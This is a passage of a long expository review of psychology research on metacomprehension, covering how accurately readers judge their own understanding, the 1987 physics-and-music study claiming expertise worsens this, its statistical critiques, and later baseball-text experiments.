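# Domain expertise and the accuracy of people's judgments of their own comprehension

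## How researchers measure whether readers know what they have understood

Metacomprehension is a reader's judgment of how well he or she has understood a text. Psychologists have measured the accuracy of these judgments since the early 1980s, mostly with university students, and usually find that it is poor. They have also studied whether domain knowledge, meaning what a person already knows about a field before reading the text, makes the judgments more accurate. A widely cited 1987 experiment with students of physics and music suggested that it does not, which is surprising because a physicist should notice when she doesn't understand a page of physics. Later studies of readers, learners and professionals have had mixed results, partly because researchers measured different things.

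The accuracy of these judgments matters because people act on them. Glenberg and Epstein (1987), in *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, pointed out that a reader short of time stops working on a text once he believes he has understood it, and that a student with the same belief declares herself ready for the exam. If the belief is wrong, neither has a reason to reread. An expert who vouches for a document written by a colleague or an AI system is in the same position, because he stops checking once he feels that he has understood it.

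### Contradictions that readers missed

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, showed that readers can feel they have understood a text when they haven't. They gave 94 psychology students three short texts each, on the Black Death, currency devaluation and political media. An experimenter had shown the students two contradictions in a practice text, and their task included finding any others. In two of the three texts, the last sentence contradicted the one before it. One version of the politics text reported frequent swings in voters' preferences, then explained "this stability" in their opinions. After each text, the students rated their understanding from 1 to 4. The experimenters counted an illusion of knowing whenever a student missed the contradiction but still chose a 3 or a 4.

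How often this happened depended on the length of the text and the wording of the last sentence. When the text was a single paragraph and the last sentence referred back to something supposedly established ("this stability"), the rate was 6%. When the last sentence presented the contradictory claim as new information ("thus stabilizing political opinions"), the rate was 15%. Adding two introductory paragraphs raised these rates to 23% and 51%, respectively.

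Of the 47 students in that condition, 29 missed the contradiction, and 24 of those 29 (51% of all 47) gave themselves a 3 or a 4. Of the 18 who found it, 16 also gave themselves a 3 or a 4, so the ratings alone barely distinguished the two groups.

In two earlier pilot studies, Glenberg and colleagues used a 1,600-word introduction to a topic in the psychology of perception, with a late passage that contradicted what the earlier text implied. In the first study, 92% of readers were confident that they understood the late passage, and in the second, 95% were. The experimenters interviewed the second group to check whether anyone had noticed the contradiction without reporting it, and nobody had.

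Their explanation was that readers assume by default that they understand, rather than actively monitoring their comprehension. They drop this assumption only when they notice a problem, such as an unknown technical term or a statement that conflicts with what they have already taken in. The implication for experts is unclear. Experts should get more warnings from false sentences, because they have more stored knowledge for those sentences to conflict with, but fewer from unknown terms, because they meet fewer of them. The researchers also suspected that people are worst at detecting their own ignorance when reading in a new field, which would favour experts.

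### The standard experiment

Planting contradictions in a text shows when readers fail to notice a problem, but it does not score how well each reader knows what they have understood. *Calibration of comprehension* (Glenberg and Epstein, 1985) gave each reader such a score, and researchers have followed its design ever since, according to *Putting the Comprehension in Metacomprehension* (Wiley, Griffin and Thiede, 2005).

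Participants read a set of short texts on various topics, 15 in the original study. For each text, they rate their confidence that they can use a principle from it to judge whether an inference is correct. They can see the principle while giving the rating, so they need not recall it. *Enhancing Calibration* (Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues, 1986) used versions of the same 15 texts and a rating scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Participants are then tested with an inference, which they mark as true or false. The researcher computes how closely each participant's ratings and test results are related. In many later versions, each text has several questions, and participants predict how many they will answer correctly.

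Glenberg and Epstein later reported that the correlation between confidence and performance did not differ significantly from zero in any of their three 1985 experiments. They had tried to improve students' accuracy in two ways, according to Andy Matuschak's reading notes on the study. In the first experiment, some students judged each text immediately after reading it, while others judged all of them at the end. In the second, some students saw sample questions with answers so that they knew what sort of inference to expect. Neither approach helped much. In another laboratory, Maki and Berry had students read a chapter of a psychology textbook and found a weak correlation for the first half of the chapter and essentially none for the second.

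Later work has found readers to be slightly more accurate. Maki put the average correlation across 25 studies from her own laboratory at .27, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2019), in *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, gave the same figure as the usual result of several reviews. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval on metacomprehension*, a 2026 paper, still puts the typical value between .25 and .27. By comparison, Wiley and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had memorised pairs of words predicted their own recall with a correlation of .93. People can evidently judge their own learning very well under some conditions, but understanding a text is harder to judge than remembering a word.

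### Three measures of accuracy

These correlations all measure one kind of accuracy, but the word "calibration" is used for more than one kind. Glenberg and Epstein used it for the correlation just described. Many later papers, including *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, a 2025 paper on confidence judgments, use it for how close people's estimates of their performance are to their actual performance. A reader can do well on one measure and very badly on the other, so it is safer to name the measure each time.

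Absolute accuracy is how close predicted scores are to actual scores. Researchers usually average the size of the gap across texts, ignoring whether each prediction was too high or too low. A smaller average means more accurate predictions.

Confidence bias is the mean predicted score minus the mean actual score. A positive number means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Because errors in opposite directions cancel, a person can have zero bias and still mispredict their score on every text.

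Relative accuracy, which some authors call resolution, is how well a person's judgments rank the texts he or she did better and worse on. The size of the numbers does not matter here, only their order. The usual statistic is gamma (G), a rank correlation that runs from -1 to 1. To compute it, take every possible pair of texts. If the text with the higher prediction also has the higher score, the pair is concordant. If the text with the higher prediction has the lower score, the pair is discordant. Pairs with a tie in the predictions or in the scores drop out. Then:

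G = (concordant pairs - discordant pairs) / (concordant pairs + discordant pairs)

A gamma of .27 means that the reader ranks about 64 in 100 untied pairs correctly, compared with 50 expected from guessing.

The measures can give very different results, as in this invented example. An expert and a novice each read five texts and answer five questions on each.

| Text | Expert predicts | Expert scores | Novice predicts | Novice scores |
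|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The expert's predictions are off by one question on four texts and exactly right on the fifth, for a mean error of 0.8. Her predictions and her scores both average 4.4, so her bias is 0. But six of the ten pairs of texts involve a tie, and in the remaining four she expected to do better on the text where she did worse, so her gamma is -1, the lowest possible value.

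On every text, the novice expects two more correct answers than he gets, so his mean error is 2 and his bias is +2, which is very poor on a five-question test. But he ranks the texts in exactly the right order. Two of his ten pairs are ties and the other eight are concordant, so his gamma is +1.

Which reader is better calibrated depends on the measure. The practical consequences also differ. If each had time to reread one text, the novice would pick the right one, but he might not see the need to reread anything. The expert would choose among the three texts for which she predicted a 4, and she had answered every question correctly on two of those. A wrong choice would do her little harm because she did well on all five texts, but it would do more if one of the three questions she missed was the important one.

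### Two traps in the numbers

Absolute accuracy and bias can change when only test scores change. Suppose the novice takes an easier test and gets two more questions right on each text. His mean error falls from 2 to 0 and his bias disappears, though he made the same predictions and knows no more about his own comprehension. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* that this produces a spurious link between ability and accuracy, because the score is used to calculate how accurate the prediction was. If everyone predicts a fairly high score, the people who get one will appear to judge themselves well. Someone who answers every question correctly cannot be rated overconfident, because no prediction can exceed a perfect score. These problems especially affect comparisons of experts with novices, since experts nearly always score higher.

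This is why many researchers prefer relative accuracy. In the example, the easier test leaves the novice's gamma at +1. But Hu and colleagues describe how multiple-choice questions distort relative accuracy too. A learner may correctly sense that he does not know something, give it a low rating and then guess the right answer, which makes his judgment look wrong. Weak learners guess more often, so this lowers their measured accuracy more. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 statistics on large datasets from two-choice tasks and found none free of problems. Gamma, among others, depended strongly on how well people did at the task.

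Gamma is also unreliable when the test has only one question per text. Readers in one of the 1986 experiments got about 70% of their true-false inferences right, which is ten or eleven out of 15. A pair of texts counts toward gamma only if the scores differ, so every pair that counts has to include one of the four or five wrong answers. The estimate of a reader's self-knowledge therefore depends on those few texts, and a reader who has understood nothing still has an even chance of getting each question right. An experiment by Rahnev gives an idea of how much data a precise estimate takes. He deliberately corrupted 2% of the confidence ratings in his data to see how much the statistics would change. On average, they fell by about one standard deviation of their ordinary fluctuation with 400 answers per estimate, but by only about a third of one with 50, which is easy to miss. Experiments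 with texts often have 15 ratings per person or fewer.

The early experimenters tried to answer this objection. In their 1986 report, Glenberg and colleagues gave 40 students four questions on each text, asking them to recognise ideas from it. Using all four questions instead of one made little difference. Only one of the eight correlations they calculated differed significantly from zero, in the group that took each test straight after reading, and they suspected that even this one was due to chance. They concluded that unreliable tests were not to blame, but two groups of 20 students are a small basis for that conclusion. Wiley and colleagues report that other researchers got better estimates of accuracy with several questions per text. The later average of .27 is higher than the early single-question results but still low, which puts it somewhere between the two positions.

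Wiley and colleagues also point out that readers can sometimes answer a question about a text's main idea from prior knowledge, without having understood the text or even read it. Adding questions does not fix this. The problem is serious for studies of expertise because an expert's score then partly reflects what she already knew, so the researcher is not measuring whether she can tell what she got from the text.

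Gamma also cannot be calculated for someone who gives every text the same rating or answers every question correctly, because none of that person's pairs count. Researchers have to leave such people out. An expert reading easy texts in her own field may well give them all the same rating and answer every question correctly.

### Judging before and after the answer

Everything so far concerns predictions, the confidence judgments people make before they answer a question. Judgments they make after answering are called postdictions and are generally more accurate.

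In the third experiment of Glenberg and Epstein's 1985 study, students rated their confidence, answered an inference question, rated how sure they were of that answer, and then predicted how they would do on a second question about the same principle. According to Matuschak's notes, the first prediction's correlation with performance was -.04, close to zero. The correlation was .33 for the rating made after answering (the postdiction) and .38 for the new prediction. The texts and readers were the same throughout, but by the later ratings the students had tried to use what they had read. Glenberg and Epstein suggest that this attempt gave them evidence of their understanding, such as how easily the relevant statements came to mind or how long it took to check the inference.

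Glenberg and colleagues found that a practice test improved readers' predictions only when it drew on knowledge and processes closely related to those the final test required, and then only modestly. Griffin and colleagues caution that a practice test on the same text in effect turns a prediction into a postdiction, a judgment made after a test, because readers can go by how the practice went instead of assessing their understanding.

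A professional who answers a factual question and then rates his confidence is giving a postdiction, a judgment made after the test. If his confidence correlates with his accuracy more strongly than the .27 typical of readers, the reason may be the timing of his judgment rather than his expertise.

### Who counts as an expert

Researchers have also defined "expert" in very different ways. Glenberg and Epstein used coursework, recruiting students who had taken at least two university courses in physics or in music theory. Others test everyone's knowledge of a field, such as baseball, and use the score to measure expertise. Others go by profession, as in a 1965 study by Oskamp, cited by Glenberg and Epstein, in which the experts were trained clinical psychologists reading case studies. Glenberg and Epstein also cite a 1981 study by Bradley in which the closest thing to experts were undergraduates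 who had ranked their own knowledge of 12 fields.

A student who has taken two physics courses knows more physics than most people but is not an expert, so results from such students may not apply to someone with 20 years of practice. Job titles indicate training and experience, but not how much a person knows about the specific topic of the text. A knowledge test comes closest to measuring that, at least for the facts it covers.

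Some researchers compare experts' judgments of their own comprehension with novices' judgments on the same texts. If experts tend to give high ratings whatever they read, that habit can be mistaken for an effect of knowledge. Other researchers compare each person's judgments inside and outside their field. This controls for personal rating habits but requires two sets of equally difficult texts, which are hard to write.

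## The 1987 experiment with physics and music students

Glenberg and Epstein's earlier experiments had found correlations near zero between readers' judgments of their comprehension and their actual comprehension. This puzzled them, because they felt able to tell what they had understood in their own reading. They came to suspect that this impression came mostly from texts in their own field, whereas their experiments used a mixture of topics that few of the readers knew well. If so, people should judge their comprehension much better inside their field than outside it.

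Alternatively, an expert may know only that she does better in her own field than in others. A physicist who expects to answer more questions correctly about a page of physics than about a page of music theory will usually be right, even if she hasn't noticed which parts of either page she failed to follow. Earlier work by Oskamp and Bradley, in which knowledge had not eliminated overconfidence, gave some support to this view. To distinguish between the two possibilities, Glenberg and Epstein had every student read texts in both fields and calculated accuracy within each field as well as across the two.

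### Students, texts and probes

Glenberg and Epstein recruited 70 people at the University of Wisconsin-Madison through posters, mailings and appeals in upper-level classes, and paid them $8 each. Participants needed at least two courses in either physics or music, not counting marching band. Because some had studied both subjects, the researchers counted each person's courses in each field and looked at how accuracy changed with the counts, rather than sorting people into physicists and musicians. The 50 students included in all the analyses had taken an average of 2.56 physics courses (range 0 to 11) and 2.76 music courses (range 0 to 15).

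Many later papers that cite the experiment call these students "experts," although the typical participant had taken two or three courses and a few had taken many. A graduate student in physics wrote 16 single-paragraph texts representative of introductory physics writing, and a graduate student in music theory did the same for music.

The students came for two sessions, between one and seven days apart. At each session they read eight physics texts and eight music texts in alternation, at their own pace, and then completed five probes for each text.

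One of the music texts described organic unity, a theory popular in the early nineteenth century that compared a musical work to a living body. It held that every part of a successful work has its own function, so no part can replace another or succeed alone. After finishing all the reading for the day, a student saw the title "Organic Unity" again and rated, from 1 to 6, her confidence that she could judge an inference about how the parts of a composition relate to each other under this theory. This rating, the first of five probes, was her prediction. She then marked as true or false the statement that, according to the theory, "it is not possible to improve some compositions by deleting specific parts," and rated her confidence in that answer. For the fourth probe, she rated her confidence that she could judge another inference about the same principle. The fifth was that inference, which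 stated that the theory does not explain why a single movement is often complete and performable without the others.

The last statement is true, since according to the theory no part can stand alone. The earlier one is presumably meant to be true too, but the theory is about successful works, and a reader who thought of a bad symphony might sensibly mark it false. Because a single answer decided whether a student had "understood" the text, a student who did so would be counted as having failed to understand it.

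Glenberg and Epstein left 20 people out of at least some analyses. Six had given incomplete information about their background. For the other 14, the researchers could not calculate every gamma they needed. These 14 had taken slightly more courses than the students included in every analysis.

### What the students could predict

For each additional physics course a student had taken, their average confidence was 0.16 points higher for the physics texts and 0.13 points lower for the music texts. Music courses showed the opposite pattern. Students answered 79% of the first physics questions and 72% of the first music questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Those who had taken more courses in a field tended to do better in it.

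Within a field, however, their predictions were almost worthless. The table gives the mean gamma for each of the three judgments.

| Judgment | Music texts | Physics texts | Relation to courses taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first question | .06 | .02 | Lower on physics texts with more physics courses |
| After the first answer | .42 | .36 | None found |
| Before the second question | .06 | .02 | Lower on physics texts with more physics courses; higher on both kinds of text with more music courses |

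Neither of the first two averages differed significantly from zero, and both were well below even the usual .27. Judgments made after answering were much more accurate. When a student's answers on two physics texts differed in both confidence and correctness, the student was more confident in the correct answer about 68% of the time. For music texts, the figure was about 71%. The number of courses a student had taken made no detectable difference to the accuracy of these later judgments.

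Glenberg and Epstein also calculated gamma across all 16 texts in each session, physics and music combined. It was .18 on the first day and .30 on the second, both significantly above zero. So students had some idea of which texts they would do well on, as long as the texts came from both the field they knew better and the other one.

The result that made the experiment famous concerns how the first predictions varied with courses taken. Glenberg and Epstein fitted an equation to each student's gamma on the physics texts:

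G = 0.374 - 0.021 × (music courses) - 0.117 × (physics courses)

For a student with the average number of music courses, 2.76, and no physics courses, the music term subtracts 0.059, which leaves a predicted gamma of .315. That is slightly better than the usual result for readers and means ranking about 66 in 100 pairs correctly. If the same student had also taken the average number of physics courses, the physics term would subtract a further 0.298, and the predicted gamma would be .017, which is about chance. The students who knew the least physics were apparently the best at telling which physics texts they had understood.

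For music texts, the equation was almost flat. Each physics course added 0.012 to the predicted gamma and each music course took away 0.025.

### Judging by one's standing in the field

Glenberg and Epstein proposed that the students were judging their expertise in the field rather than their comprehension of the text, which they called self-classification. When a student saw the title of a physics text, she asked herself something like "Am I good at physics?" and turned the answer into a rating. This explains why predictions worked across fields but failed within a field. People who think they are good at physics do answer more physics questions correctly, but that belief applies equally to all 16 physics texts, so it can't be used to predict which of them a student misunderstood.

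If the account is right, someone who knows only a student's courses should be able to predict her results as well as she can. Glenberg and Epstein tested this using equations they already had, which related average confidence to the number of courses in each field. They entered each student's course counts and used the output as simulated confidence ratings. For a student with five physics courses and no music courses, the equations give 5.3 for every physics text and 4.1 for every music text. They then calculated gamma from each student's simulated ratings and real test results.

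For the 43 students with usable data, the simulated ratings produced a mean gamma of .22, and the students' own ratings of all 32 texts produced a mean of .20. The students' simulated and real gammas correlated at .57. The equations did as well as the students, although they used no information about what any student had understood.

The .22 and the .20 match less closely than they seem to, because they are based on different pairs of texts. The simulated ratings are identical for all texts in a field, so two texts in the same field always tie. Gamma ignores ties, so the .22 comes entirely from pairs of one physics text and one music text. The students' .20 also includes pairs within a single field, which made up nearly half the total and on which accuracy was close to zero. On the mixed pairs alone, the students' own ratings must have done better than .20, possibly around .3. Course counts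 were therefore not a full substitute for the students' judgment. This doesn't refute the account, because students presumably know more about their abilities in physics and music than a count of courses can show.

At the end of the second session, the students rated how familiar they were with the topic of each text, with the texts in front of them. These ratings correlated .63 with their earlier confidence, so the variation in confidence within a field seems to have come partly from a sense of knowing the topic. However, the familiarity ratings predicted test results (gamma .23) no better than the simulated ratings, which used one number for each field.

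Glenberg and Epstein suggested that more physics courses made the predictions worse, rather than leaving them equally bad, because only people who consider themselves knowledgeable about a subject rely on that belief to judge how well they understood a text. A student who has taken no physics courses doesn't have that belief about physics, so she may have to think about whether she followed the text.

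Students should also rely less on the shortcut once they have tried to answer a question and can judge from that experience. Consistent with this, Glenberg and Epstein pointed out that courses taken had a weaker effect on confidence in answers than on predictions. But when the fourth probe asked for a new prediction, the influence of courses returned almost to its earlier strength, and accuracy fell back to about zero. This was awkward because students in their 1985 study had made much better predictions after trying one question. They attributed the difference to the 1985 texts, which came from many fields and so gave students less reason to think in terms of their own specialty. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

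The researchers acknowledged that their design encouraged participants to classify themselves by field. Participants knew that they had been chosen for their courses in physics and music, every text clearly belonged to one field or the other, and the two kinds alternated. Someone reading a single document alone would get fewer reminders of what she is supposed to be good at. But a professional whose employer asks her to check a document because of her expertise is in a fairly similar position to these students.

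### Evidence that confidence follows familiarity

Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues published the other main evidence for this explanation in *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension* (1987). They called the explanation the domain familiarity hypothesis and proposed it as a reason why almost all readers predict poorly. The article was the journal version of their 1986 report, and three of its experiments are relevant to the hypothesis.

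The first of these used 88 psychology students and the 15 texts on mixed topics from the earlier research. Glenberg and colleagues had separate groups rate familiarity and confidence because they worried that a student who had just called a topic familiar would feel obliged to sound confident about it. One group rated how familiar the principle in each text was, another tried to recall the principles, and a third rated their confidence and took the test. The researchers then averaged the results for each text and compared the averages.

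The third group felt more confident about texts that the first group found more familiar, with a correlation of .66. Recall also correlated with confidence (.40), but not after the researchers controlled for familiarity (-.03). Familiarity still correlated with confidence after they controlled for recall (.57). But familiarity had almost no correlation with the third group's test performance (.04), so their confidence seemed to be based on something that didn't predict how well they would do. These correlations are rough because there were only 15 texts.

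The word "familiar" was also ambiguous. The form quoted a sentence from the text, so students could have been reporting that they knew the subject or that they remembered the sentence. The next two experiments tried to separate these. In one, 19 students rated the familiarity of each principle, and the wording affected their ratings, which averaged 5.17 when the form repeated the text's wording and 4.59 when it paraphrased it. In the other, 20 students saw the same two kinds of sentence while rating their confidence, and the wording made no significant difference (4.87 for the original and 4.95 for the paraphrase). The researchers inferred that confidence depends on familiarity with the subject, not with the sentence. They described this support as coming "by default" and not conclusive, which seems right, since it depends on failing to find a difference among 20 people.

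None of these students were experts in a relevant field, so the three experiments do not show that expertise makes the problem worse. They also make the physics result a little harder to explain. If ordinary students reading about unfamiliar topics predict badly because they rely on familiarity, it is not clear why students without physics courses judged their comprehension of the physics texts fairly well.

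### Objections to the physics result

For almost twenty years, few people seem to have examined the statistics closely. Then Jee, Wiley and Griffin (2006), in *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension*, argued that the evidence did not support the widely cited conclusion. They also ran their own experiment with baseball texts, in which knowledge was not significantly related to relative accuracy. Griffin, Jee and Wiley revisited the issue in 2009.

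Their main objection is that people cite the paper for a claim that Glenberg and Epstein reported no test of, that the physics-course slope for physics texts is below zero. That slope was -0.117, and the slope for music texts was +0.012. The only test Glenberg and Epstein reported was of the difference between these slopes, which was significant. Two slopes can differ significantly from each other when neither differs significantly from zero, for example if one is slightly positive and the other slightly negative. Even so, Glenberg and Epstein wrote in their discussion that accuracy declined significantly with experience in physics.

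Jee and colleagues were right about the reporting, but the missing test would probably have supported Glenberg and Epstein. The paper contains enough figures to approximate it. The standard deviation was 2.38 for the number of physics courses and 0.62 for the physics gammas, so the standardized slope is -0.117 × 2.38 / 0.62, or about -0.45. With 50 students and a correlation of -.44 between the two course counts, the standard error is about 0.15. The slope is therefore about three standard errors below zero, well past the usual threshold for significance.

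The same arithmetic partly answers another complaint, that Glenberg and Epstein never reported how well their equations fitted the data. The two course counts together would account for about 17% of the variation in the physics gammas, which is not trivial, and about 4% in the music gammas. For music texts, the music-course slope is only about one standard error below zero.

These estimates assume that no small group of students had an outsized influence on the fitted line, but there is reason to think one did. Jee and colleagues noted that the course counts were highly skewed, with many students at one or two courses and a few far above. Those few have the most influence on the line, and their gammas were also the least meaningful. For a student with eight physics courses and no music courses, Glenberg and Epstein's equation for test scores predicts about 95% correct, or less than one wrong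 answer in 16. If she gets one text wrong, her gamma depends entirely on how she happened to rate that text. It is -1 if she rated it above the others and +1 if she rated it below them.

The equation for gamma also gives implausible results at the top of the range. It predicts a gamma of -.91 for a student with 11 physics courses and no music courses, which means the student would choose the wrong text in about 95 of 100 pairs. Either the decline levels off well before 11 courses, or a few unusual scores made it look steeper than it was.

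Self-classification also does not easily explain the negative gammas. A student who rates all physics texts by her opinion of herself as a physicist should have a gamma of about zero, the chance level, because her ratings carry no information about the individual texts. But the fitted line passes zero at 2.7 physics courses and keeps falling. Self-classification can account for the drop from .315 to .017, but not for any drop below that.

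Jee and colleagues also objected to using a single true-or-false question per text. Glenberg and Epstein had partly addressed this in a footnote, where they averaged each student's answers to both questions on a text and found mean gammas of .06 for music and -.05 for physics. Those figures support the claim that students predicted poorly overall, but Glenberg and Epstein did not say whether accuracy still declined with the number of physics courses taken when they used both questions.

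Students' predictions of how they would do on the second questions provide some support. The accuracy of these predictions on the physics texts again fell with the number of physics courses, by 0.092 per course, compared with a rise of 0.010 on the music texts. Because the questions were new, a few badly worded items in the first round cannot explain the pattern. But this was not an independent replication, because the same students answered both rounds and a handful of unusual ones could have produced the pattern twice.

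The music results are a bigger problem for the general claim that expertise damages self-assessment. If the claim were true, students who had taken more music courses should have been worse at judging music texts but no worse at judging physics texts. Glenberg and Epstein found no such difference. For the first predictions, the slope relating music courses to accuracy was small, negative, and nearly the same for both kinds of text. For the predictions about the second question, students with more music courses were significantly more accurate on both physics and music texts, by about 0.03 per course. Taken alone, that result would suggest that studying music improves self-knowledge, but it gets far less attention than the decline in physics.

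The number of courses a student has taken may also reflect something other than knowledge of the field. Jee and colleagues pointed out that people who know a lot about an academic subject may also be more intelligent or better readers, which was one reason they preferred to study baseball. The 1987 data give grounds for this worry. On the music texts, each additional physics course was associated with about 1.6 percentage points more correct answers, while each additional music course was associated with only about 1.2.

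Glenberg and Epstein's own check on individual differences is hard to reconcile with their main result. They correlated students' mixed-field gammas on the first day with the same students' gammas on the second. The correlation was -.03, although average confidence was very stable between the days (.84) and test scores were moderately stable (.37). They concluded that it was futile to look for personal characteristics that go with accurate self-assessment. Yet the number of physics courses a student has taken is a personal characteristic, and it does not change between sessions. The contradiction is not strict, because they did not check the stability of gamma for physics texts alone. Still, a measure with almost no consistency between sessions is weak support for a claim about who judges themselves accurately.

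The best-supported finding is that taking more courses did not improve students' predictions. Glenberg and Epstein had reason to hope that people would predict well in a field they knew, but neither the physics students nor the music students did. The decline in physics was probably real in this sample, but it comes from one field and may depend on a few people, so it can't establish a general rule about experts. The experiment also provides no evidence that expertise affects judgments made after answering.

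Students with more physics courses were more confident about physics, and they also answered more of the physics questions correctly. The experiment does not show whether students with more courses were overconfident, because a rating of 5 on a scale from "very low" to "very high" does not correspond to any particular score.

### How the claim spread

Glenberg and Epstein themselves contributed to the stronger reading by writing in their abstract, without qualification, that expertise in a domain "was inversely related to calibration." This simpler version is the one that spread. In the report that Glenberg and colleagues finished in October 1986, they summarized the same experiment more carefully, writing that expertise was unrelated to accuracy for music and negatively related to it for physics.

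The National Research Council's *Illusions of Comprehension, Competence, and Remembering* (1994), a chapter in a book on training and performance, gave an influential restatement of the 1987 experiment. It says that "experts were more confident than they should have been." This treats a low rank correlation as overconfidence, which the experiment could not measure, even though the chapter had defined calibration as a correlation one page earlier. The chapter also concludes that "an expert is even more subject to illusions of comprehension than is a novice," citing only Glenberg and Epstein's study. It does not mention that music showed no such effect, or that the experts were students who had taken a few courses. Yet it cites a 1990 critique of early work in this area, in which Weaver found that problems of method had made readers look less accurate than they were.

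According to Jee and colleagues, by 2006 the experiment had been cited more than 100 times for the claim that expertise or familiarity harms people's monitoring of their comprehension, but they knew of no replication. They attributed its popularity to its surprising result, since nearly all other research had found that knowing a field helps people understand texts and solve problems in it.

*Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue*, a later paper on how well people predict what they will remember, reports that few studies have compared relative accuracy across fields and that their results are inconsistent. Contrary to the 1987 claim, it suggests that people who know more about a topic may also know better which signs of learning to trust, and so predict their memory of it more accurately.

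## Baseball knowledge and later tests with texts

The physics result needed repeating with a better measure of knowledge and more than one question per text. Jee, Wiley and Griffin tried this with baseball, which some American undergraduates know very well and others know nothing about. They presented a first version at a conference in 2006 and published the full article, *The Effects of Domain Knowledge on Metacomprehension Accuracy* (Griffin, Jee and Wiley), in 2009.

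### The baseball experiment

Students from an introductory psychology course in Chicago read five baseball texts of about 400 words each, on bunting, corked bats, a new batting statistic, curve balls and the crack of the bat. They also read five texts on unrelated subjects, such as the potato famine and cell division. After each text, they predicted how many of five questions they would answer correctly, and after each set of five texts, they typed short answers to all 25 questions. They could not look back at the texts. At the end, they took a 45-item test of baseball knowledge.

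Typed answers left less room for lucky guesses than the 1987 true-or-false questions. Jee and colleagues also tried to write questions that even a baseball fan could not answer without reading the text. In the 2009 article, another 58 students made predictions and took the tests without reading the texts.

The students' knowledge of baseball varied widely, but few knew a lot. In the 2006 version, the average score on the baseball test was 15 out of 45. Of the 98 students with usable data, 34 scored 5 or less and only 17 scored above 30.

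The two versions probably report the same experiment. They used the same materials, the 2009 article has 101 usable readers where the earlier version has 98, and the researchers wrote in 2006 that they planned to recruit more knowledgeable people "for the present study." Chadwick's doctoral thesis, *Metacomprehension Accuracy of Health-Related Information* (2023), describes the later results as a replication of the earlier ones, but unless the samples were separate, the agreement between the results adds little evidence.

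| Result for the baseball texts | 2006 version | 2009 article |
|---|---|---|
| Average relative accuracy | .18 | about .13 |
| Correlation between knowledge and relative accuracy | -.076 | -.07 |
| Knowledge and absolute accuracy | More knowledge, smaller errors (6% of variation) | More knowledge, smaller errors (13% of variation) |
| Knowledge and confidence bias | No analysis | More knowledge, less underconfidence (18% of variation) |

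### Knowledge and relative accuracy

Students who knew more about baseball were no better or worse at telling which baseball texts they had understood. The 2006 correlation between knowledge and relative accuracy was -.076, so knowledge accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in accuracy. Jee and colleagues mistakenly printed "less than 0.1%," but the effect is negligible either way.

With 98 students, a correlation of -.076 has a 95% confidence interval of about -.27 to .12. This range excludes a decline as steep as the one among the physics students, whose accuracy fell by about 0.45 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of physics courses. Knowledge could still have a modest effect, but the sample was too small to detect one reliably.

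Each student's relative accuracy, however, is a correlation across only five texts. The correlation between two unrelated sets of five numbers varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about .5. The standard deviation among these students was .53, so almost all the differences between students could be noise, which would not correlate with baseball knowledge.

Jee and colleagues also excluded 13 of their 114 students because those students' predictions did not vary enough. A reader who gives every baseball text the same rating is behaving as the domain familiarity hypothesis predicts, so the exclusions may have removed some of the readers who fit it best. The researchers do not report how much the 13 knew about baseball.

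### Why knowledgeable readers came closer to their scores

The students who knew more about baseball did better on absolute accuracy and bias. Griffin, Jee and Wiley controlled for test scores in examining these measures, because both depend on the scores and knowledgeable students scored higher. In effect, this compares students who did equally well on the questions but knew different amounts about baseball.

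Most research on reading finds overconfidence, but the readers in this experiment were underconfident. In the 2006 version, they expected to get 2.5 questions right per baseball text and got 3.1. Higher scores alone would therefore have made the knowledgeable students' predictions less accurate. Their predictions were closer to their scores because predictions rose with knowledge even more than scores did.

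The averages and correlations in the 2006 version give a rough estimate of how much faster expected scores rise with baseball knowledge than actual scores do, if both relationships are linear. A student who scored 0 on the baseball test would expect about 1.8 correct answers per text and get 2.5. A student who scored 40 would expect 3.7 and get 4.1. The underestimate shrinks from about 0.7 of a question to 0.4.

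The result is less encouraging about experts in general than it first appears. With test scores held constant, "less underconfident" just means that among students with the same score, those who knew more about baseball tended to have predicted higher scores. That extra confidence makes predictions more accurate when people underrate themselves, as they often do on easy questions, but would make them less accurate when people overrate themselves.

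The sample also limits the result, because the knowledgeable students were baseball fans, not professionals. A fan who is confused by an article about curve balls has little reason to deny it to himself, but a physicist may find it harder to admit that he can't follow a page of physics.

### Whether fans judged by familiarity

Griffin, Jee and Wiley also tested Glenberg and Epstein's explanation that experts rate their comprehension by their standing in the field. They asked the readers how familiar they were with each topic. If the explanation were right, predictions should have followed these familiarity ratings more closely among the readers who knew the most about baseball. But knowledgeable readers relied on topic familiarity no more than the others did.

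The 58 students who had not read the texts provided another test, because they could base their predictions only on what they already knew. On average, they were slightly overconfident, by 0.20 of a question, while the students who had read the texts were underconfident by 0.38.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, reading raised scores by 0.58 of a question more than it raised predictions, so the readers underestimated how much they had learned from the texts. This fits a weaker version of the familiarity explanation, in which readers at every level of expertise base their predictions partly on what they knew beforehand and adjust too little for what they have just read. It does not support the claim that experts are especially prone to this.

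Griffin, Jee and Wiley concluded that the knowledgeable readers made better use of familiarity when predicting their overall performance. This is plausible, and it fits the 1987 results, in which students had some idea which field they would do better in but not which texts they had misunderstood.

### Texts that are hard to tell apart

The baseball readers' average relative accuracy of about .13 was low even by the standards of this research. The same students averaged .32 on the other five texts, which were on unrelated subjects. One possible reason is that readers confuse texts on similar topics and so struggle to remember which ones gave them trouble. But the two sets of texts also differed in other ways, since the researchers had not designed them to be equivalent.

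A group at the same university tested this idea in two experiments published in 2023. In the first, 160 students read six excerpts from an introductory psychology textbook and predicted their scores on five questions about each. Some students read six excerpts on closely related topics, mostly from social psychology, such as conformity and cognitive dissonance. The others read three of those excerpts and three from other areas of psychology, on aphasia, classical conditioning and intelligence testing.

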